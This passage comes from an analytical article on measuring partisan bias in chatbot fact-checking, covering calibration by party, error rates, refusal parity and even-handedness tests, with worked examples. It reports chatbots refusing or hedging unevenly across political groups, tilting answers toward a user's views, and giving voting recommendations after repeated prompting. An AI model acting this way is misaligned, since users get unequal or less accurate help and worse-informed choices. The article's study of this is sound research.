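A single left-right scale also misses some disagreement about health. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second dimension improved its predictions. They interpret this dimension as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left-right disagreement, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. COVID-19 and Ukraine were the most extreme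 topics on this dimension. Some of the unpublished notes may have been unhelpful for other reasons. But if accurate notes that rely on official sources tend to go unpublished, the published notes will undercount false claims from whichever side attacks those sources more often, and the measured gap between the parties could be too small instead of too large.

The older majority rule settled more notes, but with less assurance that opponents agreed. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared contributors before and after February 2022, when Twitter replaced it with a rule that required agreement between opponents before a note was published. Ratings became less divided into two opposing camps, although contributors rated each other's notes more negatively overall. Ten independent evaluators also judged 160 notes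 from the two periods and gave the later ones higher scores on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so it isn't clear that the notes themselves were any better.

People on both sides can also share a mistake, especially about a subject that neither knows well, and they can disagree about something that records settle. A published note is therefore fairly strong evidence that a post was misleading, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it wasn't. If a developer treated every post without a note as true, the training labels would mark many false claims as true, most of them on the most divisive subjects.

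A better estimate would start with a random sample of the claims that users put to the chatbot, each assigned to a side under a published rule. Labellers from both camps would judge every claim, including the ones that neither finds suspicious, and the developer would calculate base rates separately from each camp's labels. If Side B had the higher rate even according to its own labellers, bias against Side B would be a poor explanation for the difference. If each camp's labels made the other side look worse, the developer would have two incompatible sets of base rates, and calibration could not show which to use. The disputed claims would need checking against records, which won't settle all of them.

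## How language models' fact-checks differ by party

On X in 2025, language models rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats' posts. Whether they also make more mistakes about one party is less clear and seems to depend on the model. No published study appears to have tested whether a model's stated confidence is equally calibrated for both parties.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

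*@Grok Is This True?* analyzes 1,671,841 fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity. Both chatbots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Users chose which posts to submit, and both Democrats and Republicans asked more often about Republican posts. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Since the gap appears on both, it probably doesn't come only from one party's supporters picking out their opponents' worst posts.

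When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the post true and the other called it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers access directly did better than the bot on X, and about as well as the humans. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a September 2026 revision of the study, which counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok looks nearly as reliable as a professional by this measure, but partly because the professionals disagree so much.

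These agreement rates combine both parties' posts and both kinds of mistake. A chatbot could match fact-checkers on 80% of each party's posts while flagging true posts from one party as false and accepting false posts from the other.

Such mistakes would affect what people believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

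### Why a higher flag rate settles little

A side's flag rate depends on how many of its claims are false and on both of the model's error rates:

flag rate = base rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

Very different models can therefore produce the same flag rates. In the table, the model's treatment of Side A stays the same, and the other rows show three ways it could treat Side B.

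| | Base rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 20% | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| Side B, with the same error rates | 40% | 20% | 10% | 38% |
| Side B, with more false alarms | 20% | 20% | 27.5% | 38% |
| Side B, with more misses | 40% | 55% | 10% | 24% |

A model that flags 24% of Side A's claims and 38% of Side B's might be equally accurate about both sides, with Side B making more false claims. Or the two sides might be equally truthful, and the model might be wrongly flagging more than a quarter of Side B's true claims. A model that flags 24% of each side's claims could still be missing more than half of Side B's false ones. On X, evidence from Community Notes and Republican raters makes it more plausible that the gap reflects a real difference in how often each side makes false claims, but a model could also add some bias of its own.

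Error rates by party would distinguish these cases, but measuring them requires more labelled posts than the Grok study's 188, which average 47 for each combination of party and truth. If the false alarm rate were 10% for one party and 15% for the other, researchers would need about 680 true posts from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would mean collecting more than 1,300 posts per party, because roughly half of the posts that users ask about may be false. Wack and Warren studied requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it rated 51.4% true.

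*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) studied how ChatGPT's fact-checks affected belief in political headlines. Its design is suitable for comparing parties, but it used far too few headlines. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, there were 40 headlines, half of them true, and each half had ten that favoured Democrats and ten that favoured Republicans. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. With only ten headlines in each group, a single verdict would change that group's error rate by ten percentage points.

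### Accuracy on PolitiFact's claims

DeVerna, Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 claims. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so random guesses would be right about one time in six.

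Without outside information, GPT-4o chose the right rating 27% of the time. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 42%, but reasoning made little difference for most models. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored 77%. Search didn't help Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited web pages.

The researchers also gave the models curated evidence, in the form of the PolitiFact article summaries that most closely matched each claim. With six summaries, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 86%, and the version with search reached 92%. Across all the models, curated evidence raised the average F1 score by 233%. (F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and here it gave all six ratings equal weight.)

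But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so the gain mainly shows that models can recognise and repeat a verdict they are given. Search has a similar problem, since GPT-4o with search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its fact-checks. A model can't look up a verdict on a new claim that nobody has fact-checked yet.

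DeVerna, Yang and colleagues report accuracy by rating and year, but not by the speaker's party. Other researchers could calculate accuracy by party from the published data, which include who made each claim, although sources such as "Facebook posts" have no party. The prompts also named the speaker "to assist" the model, so a model could have treated the speaker's party as evidence. Finding out would require a second run without the names.

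When the GPT models searched the web, they tended to cite reliable sites with left-leaning audiences, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. Even if these sites are accurate, a model that relies on them may catch a larger share of Republicans' false claims than of Democrats' if the sites examine Republicans' claims more thoroughly.

### Audits of errors by side

Just Facts, an American research institute, tried to measure which side's falsehoods chatbots repeat. Its president, James Agresti, describes the test in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each meant to draw out a falsehood that it attributed to the left or the right. One question asks whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation. Donald Trump has said it does, but the country ranked fifth out of 36 developed nations in 2020. Another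 asks whether government funding per college student has risen or fallen since 2000, after inflation. It has risen by 31%, but Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, counting only state and local money, said it had fallen.

The table shows how often each chatbot chose a wrong answer.

| | Questions on the right's falsehoods | Questions on the left's falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 6% | 25% |
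| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9% | 19% |
| Grok 4.3 | 27% | 16% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. With four chatbots, the chance that at least one gap would reach significance by luck could be as high as one in five. The samples are also smaller than they look. ChatGPT got 2 of 33 questions about the right's falsehoods wrong, and 17 of 67 about the left's. These counts are inferred from the only division of the questions that fits the percentages and the reported total of 74 wrong answers.

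The two sets of questions may not have been equally hard. If the questions about the left's falsehoods were harder, even an unbiased chatbot would get more of them wrong. But difficulty can't easily explain why Grok did better than ChatGPT on those questions and worse on the others, because both answered the same questions. The test is therefore better evidence that Grok leans to the right of ChatGPT than that either chatbot is biased toward one side.

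Just Facts wanted questions whose answers no informed person could honestly deny, but some of the answers depend on the exact wording. One question asks what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The official figure is 0.19%, but the share over a whole year would be larger, so a politician who quoted a yearly figure could also be right. Another asks whether the total death rate in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was higher among people who took the vaccines or the placebos. About 0.1% of each group died. The rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Just Facts treats "About the same" as the correct answer. Claude answered "Vaccine", and Just Facts counted this as a falsehood from the right, although it matches the raw death rates.

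The test also measures only one kind of error. Every question targets a falsehood, so a wrong answer roughly means that the chatbot failed to catch one. The test doesn't check whether a chatbot wrongly rejects true claims that one side likes to make, so a chatbot that disbelieved everything the left said could do very well on the left's 67 questions.

In its favour, Just Facts set its method in advance, used new accounts so that the chatbots couldn't tailor their answers to a known user, and published all the questions and answers. Agresti also acknowledges that the chatbots may have looked more accurate than they are in ordinary use, because the questions were precisely worded and many were already online.

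Forum AI found a similar political pattern when it asked the same four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Nearly 36% of all answers about elections, and nearly 52% of Grok's, contained at least one factual error. But biased answers aren't necessarily false, and these error rates count all mistakes, whichever side they help.

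If Grok leans right, left-wing bias probably doesn't explain why it flags Republican posts more often. This evidence is only indirect, because the audits tested later versions of Grok than those that answered users on X in 2025.

### When the model knows the party

Audits can't show whether a model treats a claim differently because of the party involved. Researchers can test this more directly by asking matching questions about different parties or hiding the party's name.

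Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested language models with *loaded questions*, which take a false claim for granted. One question was whether voters resented the fact that the AfD, Germany's far-right party, is not in favour of permanent border controls between EU member states. The AfD does favour them, so a good answer would correct the mistake. They took the positions of four parties from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German voting guide, and also asked direct questions about these positions to find out what each model knew. GPT-4o rejected false claims about the AfD even when its answers to the direct questions showed weak knowledge of the party's position.

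This could be a double standard, with GPT-4o rejecting claims about the AfD on less evidence. But the researchers also counted answers like "I don't know enough" as rejections, so GPT-4o may just have given such answers more readily about the AfD. And because every loaded question contained a false claim, a model that rejected everything about the AfD would have had a perfect score. To measure how often GPT-4o rejects true claims, the researchers would have needed loaded questions that assumed something true. The experiment also tested claims about a party, which may come from its opponents as easily as from its own politicians.

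In earlier research, the prompt named the speaker's party. In a preliminary test, *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that older models' accuracy at detecting misinformation varied with the party named.

Their main experiments suggest how a party label might do harm. They asked models where Republicans and Democrats stand on issues such as health insurance and compared the answers with surveys of each party's supporters. The models tended to exaggerate the differences. The researchers describe the exaggeration with a number, γ (gamma):

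model's estimate for a party = actual position + γ × (actual position − other party's position)

An accurate model would have a γ of 0. The average was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for people who made the same guesses. Jeoung and colleagues did not measure whether models exaggerate differences in honesty. If a model exaggerated them with a γ of 0.89, it would estimate that 58% of Side B's claims were false instead of 40%, and 2% of Side A's instead of 20%. Using the speaker's party would then make the model's scores less calibrated, even though the base rates do differ.

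Party names still affect newer models' answers. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on the positions of German and Dutch parties in the 2025 elections. Each model read a passage about a party's position and then explained it to a user. In some runs, the researchers made the passage vague or added another that contradicted it. They also replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A". On the German questions, the models' average score for accurate, impartial and suitably confident answers was 97% with clear evidence, 85% with vague evidence and 80% with contradictory evidence. The failures varied with the party labels, which the researchers take as a sign that the models relied on prior beliefs about the parties.

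One part of that score, called "epistemic calibration", comes close to calibration by side. Three other language models judged whether each answer sounded confident when the evidence was clear and uncertain when it wasn't. But they compared the answer's wording with a passage, so the score doesn't measure whether stated probabilities match how often claims are false. A model could hedge whenever the evidence is unclear and still give a 90% probability of being false to a set of claims when only 70% of them are false.

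### How to measure calibration by side

A proper test would group each party's claims by the probability of falsehood the model assigns them, in bands such as 60–70%, and calculate the share of claims in each band that are false. Plotting those shares against the assigned probabilities gives a *calibration curve*. Comparing the parties' curves would show whether claims given a 65% probability of falsehood are false equally often for both.

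This test needs a random sample of real requests and labellers from both parties, like the estimate of base rates in the previous section. Published fact-checks would be a poor substitute, since Wack and Warren calculate that 39 professional organisations rated as true only 8% of the claims they checked, compared with 51.4% for Grok. Recent claims are preferable, because a model with search could copy existing fact-checks of older ones. If a post makes several claims, each should get its own score. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) notes that one confidence score for a whole answer may reveal too little about how reliable each claim in it is.

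The labellers should not see the model's scores, but even then their mistakes would distort the curves. Suppose they mislabel a random 10% of claims. Of the claims that have a 90% chance of being false, only 82% would then be labelled "false" (81% correctly and 1% by mistake), and a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident. If the labellers mislabelled only one party's claims at this rate, the two parties' curves would be eight points apart at that score, even though the model was equally well calibrated for both. Researchers should plot the curves separately with the labels from each party's labellers. They could also plot them for the claims on which both groups of labellers agree, although those claims will probably be easier than average.

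The probability a model gives also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, for some wrong answers, models' confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared to come from the user but as high as 60% when it appeared to be their own. Researchers should therefore ask for the probability before the model gives a verdict, and use the same wording for both parties' claims.

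They should also run the test with the speaker's name, without it, and with the name of a speaker from the other party. Another run should use neutrally reworded claims, because *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models can infer people's politics from their online writing, including conversations about subjects other than politics.

The number of claims needed depends on the size of the gap that researchers want to detect. Suppose q is the share of claims in a band that are false and d is the difference between the parties. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about

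claims per side in the band = 7.84 × 2q(1 − q)/d²

The table uses the 60–70% band, with q at 65%. The last column is based on the assumption that only 5% of claims fall in this band, because models may score most claims near 0% or 100%.

| Gap between the parties | Claims per side in the band | Claims per side in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90 | 1,800 |
| 10 points | 360 | 7,100 |
| 5 points | 1,430 | 28,500 |

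Researchers can reduce the cost by having the model score many claims and sending the labellers a higher proportion of those with middling scores. This doesn't bias the curves, as long as the researchers choose the claims in each score band at random. But they must correct for the uneven sampling when they calculate base rates or error rates.

A simpler check measures the gap between the average score for each party's claims and the share of those claims that are false. If the model's mean squared error is 0.1, about 630 claims per party would be enough to detect a five-point difference between the two parties' gaps. But scores that are too high for some claims can cancel out scores that are too low for others, so a model could pass this check and still have very different curves for the two parties.

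Researchers could also use the same labelled claims to measure each party's flag rate, false alarm rate and miss rate at the chatbot's threshold. They would have to repeat the test with fresh claims for each major new version of the model, because both the model's errors and the parties' base rates can change.

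## Refusing at equal rates

A chatbot that gives no verdict on a claim can't flag a true claim as false or accept a false one, so refusing can seem to avoid unequal error rates. Because refusals are easy to count, a developer might try to show balance by having the chatbot refuse both sides equally often. Whether equal refusal rates make sense depends on why the chatbot refuses. It may be unsure whether a claim is true, or a user may have asked it to assert something false.

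### When the model is unsure

Suppose a calibrated model gives every claim a 5%, 50% or 95% probability of being false. It passes claims at 5%, flags those at 95% and refuses to judge those at 50%.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5%, passed | 700 | 500 |
| Scored 50%, refused | 200 | 200 |
| Scored 95%, flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Base rate | 23% | 41% |

The model refuses 20% of the claims on each side, even though Side B makes many more false ones. Its refusal rate depends on how many claims are doubtful, not on how many are false. The model also stays calibrated, because the claims it still judges are false as often as their scores predict.

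The error rates are still unequal. Among the claims it judges, the model flags 5 of Side A's 670 true claims (0.7%) and 15 of Side B's 490 (3.1%). It misses 27% of Side A's false claims and 8% of Side B's.

Equal refusal rates become a problem when one side makes more doubtful claims. Suppose Side B instead has 500 claims scored 5%, 350 scored 50% and 150 scored 95%, while Side A's claims stay the same. The table compares three policies, with wrong verdicts rounded to whole numbers.

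| | Refusals, Side A | Refusals, Side B | Wrong verdicts, Side A | Wrong verdicts, Side B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every doubtful claim | 200 | 350 | 40 | 33 |
| Refuse 200 on each side | 200 | 200 | 40 | 108 |
| Refuse 350 on each side | 350 | 350 | 33 | 33 |

To refuse only 200 claims on each side, the model would have to judge 150 of Side B's doubtful claims. These verdicts would be no better than coin flips, so about 75 would be wrong. To refuse 350 on each side, it would have to withhold 150 confident verdicts on Side A's claims, about 142 of them right. Refusing at the same level of doubt on both sides avoids both problems, but the model then refuses 20% of Side A's claims and 35% of Side B's. A model that reports probabilities need not refuse at all, since "50%" is a calibrated answer to the doubtful claims.

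*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found a similar pattern in software that predicts whether pupils will answer maths questions correctly. When set to withhold a fifth of its predictions, the software withheld 15–18% for pupils in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes the difference to the harder questions that older pupils get and doesn't consider it unfair. The developer of a political fact-checker could make the same defence only if the model had searched equally thoroughly for evidence about both sides, because careless research on Side B's claims would also make more of them seem doubtful.

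### When the request is for a falsehood

Suppose users ask a model to write posts asserting factual claims, and the claim is false in 20% of Side A's requests and 40% of Side B's. A model that correctly identified every false claim and refused only those requests would refuse at those rates. If its developer required a 30% refusal rate on both sides, the model would have to refuse some accurate posts for Side A and write some false ones for Side B, for the same reason that equal flag rates force errors.

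As evidence improves, fewer claims remain in doubt, so refusals from uncertainty shrink towards zero on both sides. But refusals to assert falsehoods move towards each side's base rate of false claims. If those rates differ, the gap persists however much the model learns.

The model can often write the post with the correct figures and point out the change instead of refusing. Both sides then get help, although one side's users get more corrections.

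A total refusal rate combines refusals of false requests with refusals of doubtful ones. If a model refused 40% of requests from each side, Side A's refused requests could be half false and half doubtful, while Side B's were all false. The equal totals would hide the fact that only Side A had requests refused because of doubt. Developers could prevent this by recording the reason for each refusal. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites an argument by Lenders and colleagues that people need to know why a model declined to make a prediction as well as why it made one. It also notes that most methods abstain based on confidence scores or thresholds that users choose.

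### How abstention affects gaps between groups

Letting a model abstain when it is unsure is called *selective classification*. It makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but some groups may benefit much less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. In a task that asked whether one sentence followed from another, abstaining on half of the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the group with the second lowest. In a task about hair colour, accuracy fell for the lowest group, because the model was more likely to be wrong about those photographs when it was more confident.

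The cause was often a misleading shortcut. Doctors usually treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and confidently miss the fluid in untreated patients. A political fact-checker could make the same mistake if it learned that one side's slogan usually accompanies false claims. It would confidently label true claims containing the slogan as false, and a rule to refuse when unsure wouldn't catch those errors.

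Jones and colleagues also tested models trained to be about equally accurate for every group without abstaining. Abstaining then improved these models' accuracy for every group. The training required group labels, so a developer using the same method would need to know which side each training claim came from.

Later research disagrees about whether abstention helps fairness. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) argues that a classifier can be fair and accurate if it can abstain on some cases, with a separate abstention rate for each group. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), however, methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures in a test on income data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen gaps when under-represented groups account for most of the uncertainty. In politics, such a group might be a small party whose claims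 journalists seldom check.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured how many more questions language models refuse when their error rate must stay within a limit for every group of questions. They chose a confidence threshold meant to keep a model's errors to 10% of the questions it answered. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, errors exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials with a single threshold. Separate thresholds for groups defined by subject and difficulty eliminated the violations for two of the three models on one multiple-choice test, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a second test, they either refused every question or still slightly exceeded the limit.

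A model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison has to hold the share answered constant, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues. For political claims, an evaluator could plot each side's error rate as the model refuses more of that side's claims. If the model had a higher error rate on Side B's claims at every share answered, it would have worse evidence about Side B, and the plot would show this whatever refusal rates the model used.

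### What chatbots refuse

Chatbots also refuse because their developers don't want them to take sides. These refusals mostly concern values or voting, where there is no base rate of false claims, so refusing both sides at equal rates doesn't worsen calibration.

Refusals of one-sided requests are uncommon. They ranged from almost none to 9% of responses across six models in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), and from 1% to 10% across five newer models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. These overall rates don't show which side's requests a model refuses more often. Models with similar overall rates can also differ in how evenly they refuse. In *Poli-Bias*, the study of matched prompts about international conflicts, GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21% of prompts and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused 22%. But GPT-OSS-120B refused only one prompt of a pair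 4% of the time, while Qwen3.5-122B did so 18% of the time.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared how often assistants refused users with different political views. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, simulated users revealed their views in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted an answer that described both sides without endorsing any position as a refusal, which makes the refusal rates much higher than in other tests.

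When asked whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, while the other five assistants refused between 76% and 100% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 were more likely to refuse conservatives. Since the question is about values, a difference in how often each side makes false claims can't justify any of these gaps.

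A model can refuse liberals and conservatives at equal rates and still treat the users it does answer unequally. Grok 4.3 refused both groups at about the same rate, but on a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), the positions it took averaged about 4 with strongly liberal users and almost 0 with strongly conservative ones.

Climate change is a better test of refusals about facts. Five assistants almost always took a position, whoever asked, although Grok played down the problem when answering sceptics. Google's Gemma 4 took a position in only 52% to 58% of its answers to sceptics, the users most likely to be mistaken, compared with at least 96% of its answers to other users. Every user asked the same question, so a lack of information about the climate can't explain the gap.

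Refusals also depend on the topic. When *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models a short biography of the user, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of prompts about abortion, 4.5% about Gaza and 2.5% about Ukraine. These differences can make a model refuse one side more often even if it treats both sides the same on every topic. Suppose a model refuses 72% of questions about abortion and 3% of all others. If abortion accounts for 20% of Side A's questions and 10% of Side B's, the model will refuse about 17% of Side A's questions and 10% of Side B's. An evaluator should therefore compare refusal rates within each topic.

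Some chatbots that first refuse a political question answer it after a few more prompts. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, some mentioning that the user was in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent, and Gemini gave none to anyone. A test that compared only the liberal and the conservative would have shown equal refusal rates and missed that four of the chatbots treated the independent differently.

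OpenAI objected that the experiment didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic reported that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. But some voters do ask for such advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic options in a mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman.

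### Guessing instead of refusing

The examples above assume that a model refuses when it is unsure, but many models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

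In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly (57%) but wasn't among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Answering many questions correctly and recognising the limits of one's knowledge are evidently separate skills. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest shares of correct answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

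These questions aren't sorted by political side, so we can't tell from the rates whether a model guesses more about one side. But a model that guesses equally often about both sides can still harm one more. If a model answers 60% of the doubtful claims in the second example by tossing a coin, it will make about 60 mistakes on Side A's 200 doubtful claims and 105 on Side B's 350.

How tests are scored affects how much developers gain by reducing guesses. Artificial Analysis says its AA-Omniscience Index subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. In the company's broader Intelligence Index, however, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the total and avoiding wrong guesses for only 5%.

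A model can achieve a low guessing rate by refusing too often, so a low rate doesn't always show good judgement. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. The three small models that declined most often also tended to decline more often than others when asked about real things. A test of political refusals should likewise include claims that a good model can easily settle.

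### Hedging as a partial refusal

A model that calls a claim "complicated" and gives no verdict has partly refused, even if it writes several paragraphs. Such hedging is misleading unless the evidence is uncertain. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a 2024 test, Claude described allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 as "a complex political issue". It should have mentioned that several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's victory.

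Hedging can damage calibration even when refusing would not. Suppose the model, instead of withholding 350 verdicts on each side, describes those claims as about equally likely to be true or false. That is correct for Side B. On Side A, the 350 consist of 200 doubtful claims and 150 on which the model is confident. If those 150 come from the claims it scored at 5%, only about 31% of the 350 are false, so its stated probabilities are wrong for Side A. Refusing would have left the remaining scores calibrated.

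de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, measured hedging on leading questions about US elections, with topics such as voting machines and voting by noncitizens. In English, Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers 22% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 18%. The other four models did so no more than 4% of the time. All six were better at refuting specific claims about past election fraud than looser concerns. Five of them failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting" (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

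These rates don't compare the parties. But if a model hedges equally on every false election claim and one side makes more of them, more of that side's claims will get vague answers when they should be corrected. To tell justified hedging from evasion, an evaluator would need to compare each hedge with the evidence for that claim. Counting words such as "however" would only show how cautious the answer sounded.

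### Who bears the cost of silence

A chatbot could refuse both sides at equal rates by never judging political claims. In this section's first example, it would then fail to correct 95 false claims from Side A and 285 from Side B that it could have flagged. It would also fail to support 665 true claims from Side A and 475 from Side B. In return, it would avoid only 5 false alarms for Side A and 15 for Side B.

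This policy helps politicians who make false claims and hurts those whose true claims are disputed. It also hurts readers, especially those who mostly hear Side B's claims, because they encounter more falsehoods that the chatbot could have corrected. Many of these readers are probably Side B's supporters, so a rule meant to protect Side B from unequal treatment could leave its voters worse informed than Side A's.

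A refusal does less harm if it directs readers to a reliable source, and chatbots vary widely in how often they do this. De la Fuente and colleagues found that, in English, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 pointed users to reliable sources in more than 90% of their answers to the leading election questions, but Muse Spark did so in 42%. The States United Democracy Center studied nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

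## Arguing for both sides when the evidence is unequal

Suppose supporters of Side A and Side B each ask a chatbot for a speech about a local tax, and the facts favour Side A. The chatbot can put equal effort into both speeches without writing anything false, but it can't always make them equally well supported.

### Making a case without asserting it

A model that gives a claim an 80% chance of being false can write the best case for the claim on request and still answer "80%" when the user asks how likely it is to be false. Calibration applies only to that answer, because the requested case doesn't state the model's own verdict.

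The speech's factual claims are different, because "the tax eliminated 300 jobs" is true or false whether it appears in a speech or a fact-check. Listeners also may not know that a chatbot wrote the speech. An accurate model can choose which true facts to use and which values to appeal to, but it has to leave out false claims.

A model that uses only true claims often has enough for both sides. Suppose each side's supporters commonly make 20 factual claims about the tax, and 4 of Side A's and 8 of Side B's are false, which matches the base rates used so far. The model then has 16 true claims for Side A and 12 for Side B. A short speech needs perhaps five, so the model can write a good one for either side. But a long briefing that used every true claim would contain more for Side A. To make the briefings equal in length, the model would have to either include four of Side B's false claims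 or withhold four of Side A's true ones. Withholding them keeps every sentence true, but Side A's supporter gets less help than the model could have given, and a reader who compares the briefings will think the evidence is closer than it is.

The same problem arises with the quality of evidence. If Side A has the tax office's records and Side B has a survey of 50 shopkeepers, the model can put equal effort into both cases, but it can't make them equally strong and stay accurate. A test that requires equal strength therefore conflicts with accuracy.

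### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test of November 2025 gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. It has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the replies on three measures:

- *Even-handedness*: whether the model helps with both requests, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
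- *Opposing perspectives*: how often a reply includes counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty.
- *Refusals*: how often the model declines.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of replies, compared with 31% for Llama 4.

Anthropic separately says that it wants Claude to be accurate, but none of the three measures scores accuracy. A model could do well on even-handedness by inventing an equally impressive study for each side, and could lose marks for accurately reporting that the evidence is strong for one position and weak for the other. The risk is small for persuasive essays if both positions have plenty of true material. It is larger when the test asks what research supports a position or asks the model to evaluate the evidence for it, because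 the right answer then depends on how much research exists.

Four models scored at least 94%, so unequal evidence evidently didn't lower their scores much. We can't tell from the scores whether most of the positions had enough evidence behind them or the models made weak cases look as well supported as strong ones.

The result for a lopsided pair also depends on the grader. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% among human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic reports in the study's appendix that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs where one side got noticeably better arguments and evidence, while Claude marked the same pairs as uneven. GPT-5's more lenient grade was the better one if the imbalance reflected the actual evidence, but not if the model had worked harder for one side. Neither grader had a separate list of the available evidence to tell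 which was the case.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

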